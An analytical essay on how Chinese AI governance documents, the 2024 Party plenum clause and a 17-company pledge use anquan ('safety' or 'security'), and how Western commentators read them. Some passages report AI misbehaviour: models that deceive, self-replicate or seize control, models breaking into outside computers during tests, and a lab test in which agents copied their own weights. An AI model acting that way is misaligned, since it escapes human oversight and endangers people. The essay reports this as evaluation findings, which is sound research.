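One version of the requirements, the TC260 document of February 2024, mentioned catastrophic risks, which the October 2023 draft had not. A sentence added to the general provisions told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify". It also told them to focus on the danger that people might use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

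CSET translated this last part as "security risks", in line with its rule that deliberate harm belongs under security. The translation therefore uses "security" in the only sentence in the document that most Western specialists would regard as being about catastrophic AI safety, and uses "safety" for the sections on pornography and copyright.

The sentence was in Chapter 4, but the assessment that companies had to submit covered only Chapters 5 to 8. A company could therefore meet every requirement in its assessment without doing anything about deception or biological weapons.

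In May 2024 the first draft of the national standard dropped the sentence without explanation, and the final version did not restore it. The drafters may have thought a national standard should not include a duty that nobody could test. TC260 did return to the subject in September 2024, in a document that companies do not have to follow.

Neither "Basic Safety Requirements" nor "Basic Security Requirements" indicates that the standard regulates content, including through 400 questions on socialist core values. The Chinese title doesn't mention content either. The standard now in force doesn't test whether a model can deceive people or help a terrorist, as "safety" might suggest, and the 2024 document has little about these risks. The standard does include some of the protection against hackers and model theft that "security" suggests, such as checks for backdoors and regular code audits,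 but its rules on content take up much more space.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and the second in September 2025, each with an official English text. The committee chose "safety" for the English title, months after choosing "security" for the generative AI requirements.

| Date | Chinese title | TC260's English | CSET's English |
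|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求 | security | safety |
| September 2024 | 人工智能安全治理框架 | safety | |
| April 2025 | 网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求 | security | safety |
| September 2025 | 人工智能安全治理框架2.0版 | safety | |

TC260 seems to use "security" for standards and "safety" for the framework. The first two rows show a change from "security" to "safety" in 2024, but the committee went back to "security" for the national standard in April 2025. The intended audience may explain the difference. TC260 presented the first framework as a way to build consensus among governments and international organisations, and "AI safety" was by then the usual name for the subject in diplomacy.

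"Safety" and "security" alternate throughout the text of the first framework that SESEC reprinted. One proposed measure is to train more "AI safety talents", but the table at the end, which matches risks with measures, describes this as training talent in "AI safety and security". The wording of the proposal on public education changes in the same way. This is good evidence that "safety and security" often translates a single *anquan*, and that readers shouldn't look for two separate policies behind it. The translators do seem to have distinguished the words by meaning in at least one place, a passage on emergencies that mentions "AI safety hazards, AI security threats". But they also call the risk of prohibited material "information and content safety", where most translators would write "content security".

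Chinese state media have also been inconsistent. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, uses "Safety" in the framework's name, but the same page links to a story about a "security governance framework".

The framework's contents are more informative than its title. They clearly include catastrophic risks and differ sharply from the 31 risks in the standard. The first version warns that AI could make it much easier for people without expertise to design and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also has an entry on AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future", which describes systems that acquire resources, replicate themselves, become self-aware and try to "seize control from humans".

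This fear was not prominent, however. It comes last in the list of risks, under ethics, after discrimination and changes to the "traditional social order". The only technical remedy the drafters match with it is effective emergency controls for AI systems in key sectors, such as government. These might help if a system in a power station failed, but the drafters don't explain how to stop one that was copying itself to other computers.

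The Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees TC260, presented the second version of the framework as a step towards a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI ecosystem, in the words of Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that the drafters kept the earlier structure but refined the classification of risks and added principles for grading them.

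The official English uses "loss of control" for two different dangers. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes a warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. This warning concerns dangerous knowledge that terrorists might obtain by asking an AI system. The system itself may still be under control, doing exactly what its user wants.

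The second danger is that humans lose control of the AI. A new appendix on trustworthy AI addresses this first and calls for a control system at critical stages so that humans keep "the final decision-making authority". The drafters also suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". A search result for "loss of control" in the English text is therefore evidence of concern about rogue AI only if the phrase refers to losing control of the AI.

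With that caution, the concern about extreme risks in version 2.0 is real and does not depend on the English translation. Sheehan and Singer cite a Chinese-language commentary by Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who considers the attention to these risks one of the most important changes. Hong's examples are the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. The same name appears among the drafters of the February 2024 requirements, the version with the sentence on long-term risks.

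It is less certain how much the concern will affect Chinese AI companies. The framework is not binding and covers almost thirty risks without making clear which matter most to the Party. Sheehan and Singer point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change. But ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks, so companies may yet have to follow parts of the framework.

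Sheehan and Singer use "safety" for *anquan* because, according to their note, the framework's translators do so throughout. "Throughout" is slightly too strong, since one of the measures Sheehan and Singer quote, on open-source models, is about "security flaws".

### *Anquan* in a text-network study

Counting words in the original languages might avoid the translator's choice. Guo and Zhang (2026) wanted to know why the European Union, the United States and China regulate AI so differently when all three talk about safety and risk. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, they collected official AI policy texts from the three governments for 2023 to 2025 and used software to map which words tend to occur together. They start from the theory of "securitisation", which holds that an issue becomes a security matter when officials succeed in presenting it as a threat that calls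 for extraordinary measures.

The software first split the Chinese text into words, since Chinese has no spaces between them. It then moved a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which words appeared in the same window. Common words will often meet by chance, so Guo and Zhang used a score called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares the actual number of meetings with the number that chance would produce:

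NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. If one word appears in 10 percent of windows and another in 5 percent, they should appear together in 0.5 percent by chance. If they actually appear together in 2 percent, that is four times the expected rate, and the score is about 0.35. A score of 0 means that the words appear together only as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that they always appear together.

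The word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the EU texts, with a score of 0.52, and "robustness" in the American texts, at 0.38. In the Chinese texts, the word most closely tied to *anquan* was 稳定 ("stability"), at 0.24. Guo and Zhang conclude that *anquan* is "operationally synonymous with the maintenance of social order" in China, and that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name.

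An appendix to the study translates 安全 only as "safety", although the main tables give both meanings. The appendix counts 196 uses of 安全, compared with 26 uses of "safety" in the American texts. But 安全 can also mean "security", which appears another 25 times in the American texts, and the three collections differ in size, so these counts do not show that Chinese officials write about AI safety more than seven times as often.

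The one-word gloss doesn't affect the scores, because the software counted the Chinese word before anyone translated it. It doesn't undermine the argument either, since Guo and Zhang say that *anquan* combines safety with security. The problem with the comparison is that they analysed "safety" and "security" as two words in English but had only one word to analyse in Chinese. They describe *anquan* as a "super-node" that links technical matters to political ones, and take this as a sign that Chinese governance doesn't separate technical safety from national security. But Chinese used one word for both long before anyone regulated AI, and a Chinese text on food or mining would use the same word.

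The study's figures don't show that *anquan* is unusually well connected, either. It has direct links to 14 of the other 49 words in the Chinese network, and "safety" alone has links to 14 of 49 in both the European and American networks. If Guo and Zhang had merged "safety" and "security" in English, to match the Chinese, the combined word would have had between 13 and 24 links, so the English "super-node" might well have been larger than the Chinese one.

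Some of the associations also rest on very few mentions. Each mention of a word falls into about 15 overlapping windows as the software moves along the text. "Stability" appears in 135 windows of the Chinese collection, which means about nine mentions, nearly all of them close to *anquan*. "Robustness" appears in 15 windows of the American collection, which means a single mention, and that is weak evidence for a claim about how the United States understands AI safety.

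The results also depend on how the software treated compounds. It kept some whole, including 安全意识 ("security awareness"), but Guo and Zhang don't list all the entries in their dictionary. If it also kept 国家安全 ("national security") whole, those mentions did not count towards *anquan*; otherwise, they may account for part of the link with stability.

Another of the study's results is more reliable. Guo and Zhang also ranked words by their links to other well-connected words, and the top-ranked Chinese words are about generated content and how to label it. This result fits the generative AI standard, where most of the compulsory questions test a model's output, and it doesn't depend on how *anquan* is translated. The ranking may depend on which documents they collected, since "label" and "add" both rank high, and China was writing detailed rules on adding labels to AI-generated content in those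 years.

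## The Communist Party's 2024 call for AI safety oversight

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee promised to regulate the *anquan* of AI in a twelve-character clause, 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The Third Plenum decision, which contains the clause, also asked for independently controllable supply chains. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk on Concordia AI's research, Ng ranks such documents among the most authoritative signs of what Chinese leaders think. But the clause names no risks, so foreign readers who wanted to know whether the leaders feared an AI catastrophe had to work from its wording, its place in the decision and whatever the Party published to explain it.

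### One clause, five English versions

The official English translation comes from the Party's Institute of Party History and Literature. Sheehan offered a more direct translation. CSIS, in its translation of a Party study guide, rendered the same Chinese words as "safety" in a heading and "security" in the sentence below it. *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li, 2025), an article for a Beijing Normal University journal, uses "security".

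| English version | Translator |
|---|---|
| "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | Institute of Party History and Literature |
| "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" | Sheehan |
| "establish a regulatory system for AI safety" | CSIS, in the heading |
| "establish an AI security regulatory system" | CSIS, in the text |
| "Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System" | Zhang and Li |

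The Chinese text has no equivalent of "to ensure". The official translators also softened the Party's promise by translating 监管 (*jianguan*) as "oversight". 监管 is the ordinary word for what a government does to banks and food companies, and it usually becomes "regulation" in English. "Oversight" is milder, since a committee can oversee something without having the power to ban it.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) points out that the official English translation uses "safety", whereas the English versions of some earlier Chinese documents used "security". Only the English term changed, as with TC260's framework two months later.

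In their abstract, Zhang and Li, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Institute of Industrial Economics, present the new system both as a response to AI's *anquan* risks and as a way to clear institutional obstacles and release economic growth. One of their keywords is "state competition". They don't seem to have had catastrophe in mind, so "security" suits their usage fairly well. They end by asking the state to settle what the system should cover, so they evidently thought the clause left this open. They also ask for 底线原则, "bottom-line principles", meaning limits that nobody may cross. The English abstract translates this as "priority rule", so English readers miss its strictest demand.

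### The Economist's reading

Much of the early foreign commentary interpreted "safety" in a strong sense. Sheehan's first reaction, quoted in Bit Wise, was that the clause was a "big deal" and the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the top of the Party. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) also described AI safety as moving rapidly up the Party's agenda, and noted that Politburo members and prominent scientists had recently acknowledged that AI could be disastrous for humanity.

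The Economist's *Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?* (2024) called the plenum Xi's "clearest signal yet that he takes the doomers' concerns seriously". The article uses "doomer" for someone who believes that AI poses an existential risk to humanity if nobody restrains it. The plenum's decision listed AI's risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters, and called for the first time for "monitoring AI safety", which The Economist explained as a reference to the technology's potential to endanger humans.

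The article was more balanced than its headline. It described a dispute in Beijing, in which the computer scientist Andrew Yao called AI a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons, while most security officials worried more about falling behind America. Xi had written to Yao in June to praise his work on AI, but a polite letter to a famous scientist is weak evidence of Xi's own view. Most of the article's evidence for that view came from the plenum clause and a study guide for Party officials.

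Its explanation of the clause depends heavily on the English word "safety". If the official translators had written "oversight systems for the security of artificial intelligence", few readers would have thought this referred to machines endangering humans. Translating 监管 as "monitoring" also departs from the Chinese, but in the opposite direction, because it makes the Party's promise sound weaker.

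### The study guide on growth and *anquan*

The study guide seemed to be better evidence than the clause because it was more detailed. According to The Economist, it told officials to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". One forum commenter thought this sounded like Xi's usual language about the economy and wondered whether it concerned AI at all, but could not find the guide to check.

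The Chinese passage is in *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, the guide that CSIS partly translated. The answer to Question 97, on why China needs a regulatory system for AI *anquan*, contains close matches for everything The Economist reported.

| The Economist | Chinese | CSIS |
|---|---|---|
| "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety" | 摒弃以牺牲安全为代价的粗放增长 | "abandon the pursuit of extensive growth at the expense of safety" |
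| AI will determine "the fate of all mankind" | 人工智能攸关全人类命运 | "AI is tied to the destiny of all mankind" |
| AI must always be controllable | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 | "ensure that artificial intelligence is safe, reliable, and controllable" |
| Regulation should be pre-emptive, not reactive | 前瞻预防 | "forward-looking prevention" |

The line about growth does refer to AI. It is part of a long sentence on using AI to promote "high-quality development", which calls for officials to assess the unforeseen risks of "a disruptive technology such as AI". But the commenter had recognised the vocabulary correctly. 粗放 (*cufang*), "extensive", is an economic policy term for growth that comes from using more land, labour and energy instead of using them better. For decades, Chinese officials have told the country to move away from such growth. An earlier answer in the guide, about new technology in general, describes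 the economy as gradually making that change.

"Uninhibited" loses the economic meaning and makes the Party sound as if it wanted to hold AI back. The rest of the sentence suggests a milder aim, which is to regulate the industry while it expands. The writers criticise the old habit of "development first, governance later", want "development and governance at the same time", and call AI an important engine of growth.

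The answer's list of risks is the best guide to what *anquan* means here, and so to what growth would be sacrificing. According to the answer, AI may change the structure of employment, upset laws and social ethics, invade personal privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. The expected effects are on government management, economic security, social stability and perhaps global governance. The answer doesn't mention AI escaping human control, helping to build weapons or killing large numbers of people, though its "unpredictable" risks could include any of these.

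*Anquan* in the growth line is therefore very broad, and neither "safety" nor "security" covers it well. English speakers don't usually call losing a job to a machine a safety problem, and they use "security" for it only in the phrase "job security". "Safety" is a defensible translation as long as readers don't take it to mean preventing catastrophe.

CSIS's translation renders the same Chinese word as both "security" and "safety", which makes the word look more precise than it is. In a single sentence, AI has "security risks", growth comes at the expense of "safety", and officials should respond with "AI security regulation". The translation also says that Britain held the world's first "AI Security Summit", referring to the 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park that was called the AI Safety Summit in English. A reader searching the translation for "AI safety" would therefore miss the guide's most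 direct reference to the international debate.

The reference to the Bletchley summit does support The Economist's case a little, because the summit dealt with risks from the most advanced AI. The guide cites it approvingly, along with American standards and European legislation, as evidence that all countries take AI *anquan* seriously. But European legislation also covers many ordinary harms, so the writers were apparently grouping together everything that foreign governments did about AI's risks.

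The line about "the fate of all mankind" also sounds less alarming in context. 攸关 means "to have a bearing on", which is weaker than "determine". The sentence opens a paragraph on why China should take part in, and lead, the global governance of AI. The Economist joined it to the demand for controllability with "since", as though humanity's fate were the reason for keeping AI under control. In the guide, that demand repeats the 2018 slogan and appears in other paragraphs, once as a summary of Xi's words and once at the end of the passage about growth. The word "always" comes from a different sentence, which expresses the hope that AI will always develop in a direction that helps human civilisation.

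The claim about pre-emptive regulation is fair, since the answer on AI calls for prevention more than once. The sharper contrast between reacting afterwards and warning beforehand is in question 95, which covers national security risks in general.

It is also somewhat unclear how much of the guide is Xi's own work. The Economist had heard that he edited it personally, and Ng describes the official study materials as co-edited by Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body. CSIS credits the *100 Questions* to its publishers' staff. Ng's summary closely matches question 97, including the remarks on foreign legislation, so the same text may have appeared in more than one volume. The guide is authoritative commentary in any case, but treating each phrase as evidence of what Xi personally fears would be rash.

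Sheehan's article came out within days of The Economist's. He mentioned an "official explainer" on the decision that listed risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations" but did not explicitly raise the extreme risks that Western writers discuss. His description matches question 97. Both articles thus seem to have used the same Chinese text, which supports Sheehan's reading that the Party's intentions were unclear rather than The Economist's that Xi was listening to the doomers.

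### The clause's neighbours

Sheehan took the clause seriously for a different reason, its position in the decision. It closes item 51, on "public security governance", in the part on national security. Reading the item in order shows which issues the decision groups with AI, and how many different English words the official translators used for *anquan*.

| Chinese term in item 51 | Official English |
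|---|---|
| 公共安全 | public security |
| 大安全 | overall safety |
| 安全生产 | workplace safety |
| 食品药品安全 | food and drug safety |
| 生物安全 | biosafety and biosecurity |
| 网络安全 | cybersecurity |
| 人工智能安全 | the safety of artificial intelligence |

Sheehan inferred from these neighbouring clauses, and from the item's opening lines on emergencies and disaster relief, that the Party was thinking of large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural and industrial disasters or dangers to public health. He was also confident that the clause did not refer to chatbot output, because the decision covers that in a section on cyberspace and public opinion, where the Party promises to 完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制, or "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence".

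The second inference is the stronger of the two. The drafters covered generative AI and its content elsewhere, where they used 管理 ("management") and not *anquan*. If the clause in item 51 were also about content, they would have made the same promise twice. A reader who knew the binding rules for chatbots might well have otherwise expected *anquan* to refer to content here too, since it mostly had in those rules until then.

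The comparison with disasters is weaker. Workplace accidents and bad food can kill many people at once, but regulators spend most of their time on small cases, such as a factory without proper guards on its machines. A regulator that treated AI as China treats food would mostly look for defective products. The Economist mentioned only biohazards and natural disasters, leaving out food, workplaces and computer networks, which made the list more frightening.

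The topic closest to AI in item 51 is cybersecurity, which appears in the same sentence: 加强网络安全体制建设，建立人工智能安全监管制度. Sheehan noted this but gave it little weight because the cybersecurity half is vague. It deserves more weight because the National Security Commission had already grouped networks, data and AI together in May 2023, so the pairing was customary by the time of the plenum. The drafters may have added AI to the end of item 51 because cybersecurity was already there, rather than because they had compared AI with an earthquake or an epidemic.

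The official translation renders 生物安全 as both biosafety, which guards against accidents with dangerous organisms, and biosecurity, which guards against their theft or deliberate release. One sentence later, the translators refer only to the "safety" of artificial intelligence, not its "safety and security," presumably because "AI safety" was already a familiar phrase abroad. The Chinese gives no reason to think that the Party left hackers and terrorists out of its plans for AI, though someone reading only the English might conclude that it had.

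### Two kinds of commentary

The best evidence of concern about the most advanced systems is the *People's Daily* op-ed that called for "frontier safety technology" and controllable large models. Sheehan cited it as a counterweight to the official explainer. The op-ed is more specific and is clearly about the technical behaviour of AI models, but it has less authority than the explainer, which the Party prepared as a study guide for its officials. In November the newspaper gave a full page to three expert essays on overseeing AI. According to Concordia AI, one essay, on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user), warns of sudden market crashes when many agents interact and of agents that manipulate people's emotions. These dangers are new and possibly serious, but much less severe than human extinction.

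In an August 2024 interview with Xinhua, Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the Cyberspace Administration of China, explained in more practical terms what the plenum meant for his agency. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he wanted standards for safety testing and emergency response, and he wanted to prevent misuse such as leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property.

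Zhuang's list is only weak evidence against Sheehan's claim that the clause is not about content. It includes fake information, which is content, but Zhuang was discussing the whole decision, including the separate promise on generative AI. The list does show which risks the official in charge of most of China's AI rules was thinking about a few weeks after the plenum. His examples are close to the 31 risks in TC260's standard and very different from anything in The Economist.

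### Laws and plans since the plenum

A national AI law would be the obvious way to carry out the clause. The Economist reported that the law had quietly dropped off the government's agenda in the months before August 2024 because ministries disagreed. Concordia AI found that the State Council's May 2024 plan still listed the law as "under preparation", but in July a legislative official signalled that lawmakers would move slowly and would rather apply existing rules or pass minor ones. In January 2025 a Party conference on legal affairs called for legislation to fill gaps in several fields, including AI.

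Work on standards moved faster, and in the same month TC260 published a draft list of AI standards that China might develop, including some on loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that AI safety also appeared in government plans for public safety and emergencies around this time. This is the best support for Sheehan's comparison with disasters, since it is what we would expect if officials had taken item 51 literally. The Politburo's April 2025 study session also used the language of monitoring and emergency response, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* calls the plenum clause vague by comparison.

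On 28 October 2025, the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 for the first time and added an article on AI. According to the summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the state will support research, data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and "safety/security oversight". The last phrase translates 安全监管, the same four characters as in the plenum clause. This is the closest that Chinese law has come to enacting that clause, and it is in a law on cybersecurity, which is also the subject of the text closest to the clause. The article puts support for the technology ahead of supervision, and it is too general for a company to work out which dangers to test for.

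Only documents that companies don't have to follow give more detail. One is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026. The framework warns in its preface that AI has begun to speed up its own development through 自我递归提升 ("recursive self-improvement"), and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. One of its five principles includes "preventing loss of control". These passages are clearly not about content, whether the title is translated with "safety" or "security".

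According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the framework series carries out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced for an international audience in October 2023, nine months before the plenum. The framework is therefore probably not the regulatory system that the plenum promised. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television's *新闻1+1* (2026) that regulators could use the framework to judge companies, and that companies that followed it would earn their customers' trust. So the fears about self-improving AI may affect how officials inspect companies, without giving officials a new power to stop a company.

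More than two years after the plenum, the government was still working on the law. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body, announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. iFeng's *中国给AI装上"安全阀"* (2026) reports that developers and operators are to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also promised transition periods to lighten the burden on companies, and regulatory "sandboxes" where they can test new products under supervision, with some allowance for mistakes. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 had already proposed sandboxes.

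The Chinese article shows how context affects the reading of *anquan*. It opens with reports of AI systems "out of control" in Silicon Valley, then describes OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other organisations' computers during tests. This framing, which is iFeng's, makes Wang's standards look like a response to rogue AI. The remarks iFeng attributes to Wang are about standards, disclosure, international cooperation and jobs, and include a promise to monitor AI's effect on employment and support workers who suffer from it. Associated Press framed Xi's old slogan similarly in 2023, so the habit isn't confined to English-language reporters or to translation.

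Employment was the first risk on the study guide's list in 2024, and high-quality development is still the usual reason for regulating. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), a *People's Daily* article of 1 December, calls 安全可控 an increasingly important precondition for high-quality development. This is the phrase from the old rules on bank computers, and the article quotes Xi using it at the 2026 World AI Conference.

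These developments best fit a broad reading of the clause. The Party promised to regulate AI's risks in general, and officials have since applied that promise to whatever worried them at the time, from leaked data to, by 2026, systems that improve themselves. The Economist was early in reporting concern about losing control of AI, which is now easy to find in Chinese official documents, but it was wrong to read that concern into a clause and a study guide that do not mention it. Sheehan's narrower claim, that the clause was about something other than censorship, has held up, although the binding law so far supports a link with cybersecurity more than one with disasters.

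## The safety commitments of 17 Chinese AI companies

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a voluntary pledge, the 人工智能安全承诺, or "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments". The signatories included most of China's leading AI developers, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Huawei, Baidu and Tencent. Western researchers soon disagreed about what the companies had promised. Some thought the pledge showed that the companies shared Western worries about catastrophe, while others thought the companies had agreed to keep their chatbots within the Party's political limits.

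CAICT, the think tank behind the 2018 white paper, drafted the pledge through the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose secretary-general also heads CAICT. The English text from the China AI Industry Alliance (2024) lists the start-up 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and DeepSeek as "DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name, 深度求索. Someone who searched that text for "DeepSeek" could wrongly conclude that the company hadn't signed.

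### The pledge in two languages

The Chinese quoted here comes from the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, an expanded version of the pledge that CnAISDA, a network of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks, issued in July 2025. The English of the first five commitments hardly changed between the two versions, apart from the words for *anquan* (安全), so their Chinese probably changed little either.

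| What companies promise | Chinese, July 2025 | Official English, December 2024 | Closer translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A safety team, a person in charge and a system for managing risks | 符合实际需求的安全风险基线 | "realistic safety risk baselines" | safety/security risk baselines that suit actual needs |
| 2. Tests before each release or update | 场景 | "critical domains" | settings |
| 3. Protection of training data and business data | 不被人工智能模型非法输出 | "Prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models" | [confidential data] not illegally output by AI models |
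| 4. Monitoring and attack tests for hardware and software | 安全隐患 | "security vulnerabilities" | hidden safety/security dangers |
| 5. Disclosure of what a model can do, its limits and its risks | 公开披露 | "Provide clear information" | disclose publicly |
| 6. Research on new technology | 前沿安全研究 | "frontier safety and security research" | frontier safety/security research |

Most of these differences are small. The second commitment sounds a little tougher in English because "critical" describes fields such as education and law, and "rigorously", which has no counterpart in the Chinese text, describes the testers' work. The fifth sounds a little weaker because the English omits "publicly".

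The third could mislead. "Prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models" is a separate sentence in English, and a reader might take it as a promise to censor chatbots or to stop an AI system from acting without permission. In Chinese, the clause is about preventing models from leaking trade secrets and users' private information and uploaded files.

The Chinese paragraph on the first commitment contains *anquan* six times. The December English translation uses "safety" for four of these and "safety and security" for two. By July the translators were using both words every time, usually with "security" first, and had put "Security and Safety" in the title. The Chinese word was the same throughout, as it was in Xi's slogan. The translators also turned 安全治理, a single compound meaning "*anquan* governance", into "safety, security and governance", which looks like a list of three activities.

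In the Chinese preamble, self-discipline is the key to winning 社会信任, the trust of society. In the English versions, this becomes the trust of the "global community" in December and the "international community" in July, so the promise seems to be addressed to foreigners.

Only the sixth commitment deals with the newest technology. In the December version, the companies promised to assess "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in applications such as AI agents and robots. "Uncontrollable elements" is the pledge's closest reference to loss of control, but it could also describe a robot arm that moves unpredictably. The July drafters removed the phrase and added a promise to prevent 滥用 (*lanyong*, abuse) of AI in 高危场景, "high-risk scenarios". These could include biological weapons or cyberattacks, though the drafters named neither.

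In English writing on AI policy, "frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models, but the Chinese word 前沿 can simply mean "cutting-edge". In the sixth commitment, it describes research and fields of application. Concordia AI summarised the December version as a promise to "advance frontier AI safety research, particularly for AI agents and embodied AI". This is a fair summary of a long sentence, but it leaves out bias and discrimination, which makes the promise sound closer to Western work on catastrophic risk than it was.

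The pledge therefore names no catastrophic risk. It doesn't mention socialist core values, prohibited content or the Party either, so evidence for either reading has to come from outside the text.

### Singer and Colville

The first interpretation of the pledge was hopeful. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found a "strong similarity" between the pledge and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies from several countries had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both groups promised to test their models, be open about the models' limits and set up internal structures for safety. Some of the language was identical, and Singer thought the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese text. China had done something similar before, launching its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the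 Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

Singer's summary is less exact than the comparison behind it. Singer writes that both sets of companies promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, "to identify severe threats". The Chinese companies did promise red-teaming, but their text doesn't specify any threats. It calls for a focus on a model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on its performance in fields such as medicine and finance, so a hospital chatbot that recommends the wrong dose would fail such a test.

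Singer did acknowledge an important difference. The Seoul commitments centre on "redlines", levels of risk that a company must not exceed, while the Chinese pledge has more about data, infrastructure and open-source models. Singer suggested that Beijing wanted AI to help the economy and might have found red lines too restrictive.

Alex Colville of China Media Project called this an "imagined convergence" in July 2025. Ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the national standard for generative AI, which is mostly about content, and Colville concluded that the standard was probably a fair guide to what "AI safety and security" meant in the pledge. The pledge and the standard both require red-teaming, and the tests can be political. One set of sample questions, produced partly by an organisation central to drafting the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state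 power, and academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism".

Colville slightly overstates Singer's claim. Singer wrote of a "strong similarity" between two sets of commitments, whereas Colville presents it as a similarity between Chinese and foreign thinking about catastrophic risk. But Singer invited this interpretation by opening with the danger of global harm and describing a "surprising consensus" on safeguards.

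The overlap of ten companies proves less than Colville suggests. It shows that they knew *anquan* could mean content security, but not that they meant only this in the pledge. The standard came from TC260, under the internet regulator, while the pledge came from a think tank under the industry ministry. Companies that need the regulator's approval to launch a chatbot have good reason to help write its standard, whatever else worries them.

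According to Colville's own account, two scientists who contributed to the standards had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. They evidently didn't think that working on one kind of *anquan* ruled out the other. A company can likewise train its model to avoid the subject of Taiwanese independence and also test whether it helps people make nerve agents. *Anquan* covers both jobs, and the same team might do them.

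Singer's evidence about the pledge's influence, however, partly supports Colville. Singer pointed out that an earlier AIIA pledge, from 2019 and 2020, had laid the foundations for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so the new one might foreshadow regulation too. But the "safety/security evaluations" in those regulations were mainly about what people could see online. If the new pledge followed that precedent, it would lead to more rules on content.

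### What the chatbots answered

Colville also asked three models, Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1, in English, "can you recommend any Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programs?" The sample questions classify efforts to preserve Uyghur culture under "undermining national unity". The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and replied with statements about the government's work to protect the culture of every ethnic group. Qwen3 recommended some programmes and praised the government's initiatives. Zhipu's model replied to a question about Taiwan's democratisation that there was "no such thing".

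All three companies had signed the pledge, so the test is good evidence that signatories build the Party's political limits into their products, even for people who write in English. Colville used DeepSeek's model through a third-party provider, OpenRouter, which suggests that the limits are in the model and not only in a filter on DeepSeek's website. Qwen3's partial answer suggests that companies apply the limits unevenly.

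The test can't show what the companies meant by *anquan* in December 2024, because Chinese law would have required much the same answers even if no company had signed the commitments. Colville also asked about only one side of the dispute. Finding out whether the companies neglected catastrophic risks would require asking their models for help with a pathogen or a cyberattack, and making the same requests of Western models for comparison.

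Anthropic had run something close to the first half of that test. In a written question to Jack Clark in the records of the U.S. Congress (2025), Representative Haley Stevens recalled his testimony that DeepSeek's R1 answered questions about biological weapons with minimal refusal, even when the malicious intent was clear. Anthropic's own model, Claude, consistently refused. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it has an interest in this result. But if the testimony is right, DeepSeek signed the pledge and a month later released a model that was better protected against questions about Uyghur culture than against questions about biological weapons.

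### The evidence for Clark's remark

Clark also wrote the line that Colville quoted against the optimists, "China cares about the same safety risks as us". It is part of the headline of Clark (2025), in the 28 July newsletter *Import AI 422*. Clark doesn't mention the pledge, and the only evidence given for the headline is a study of about 100 pages by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution that isn't among the 17 signatories.

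The laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models for dangerous abilities, including helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and copying themselves to other machines. To test self-replication, it gave AI agents access to a realistic computer cluster and checked whether an agent would install a working copy of itself, including its weights, without human supervision. Alibaba's Qwen models were among those with the greatest risk of uncontrolled copying. Most models also complied with openly harmful requests about chemistry.

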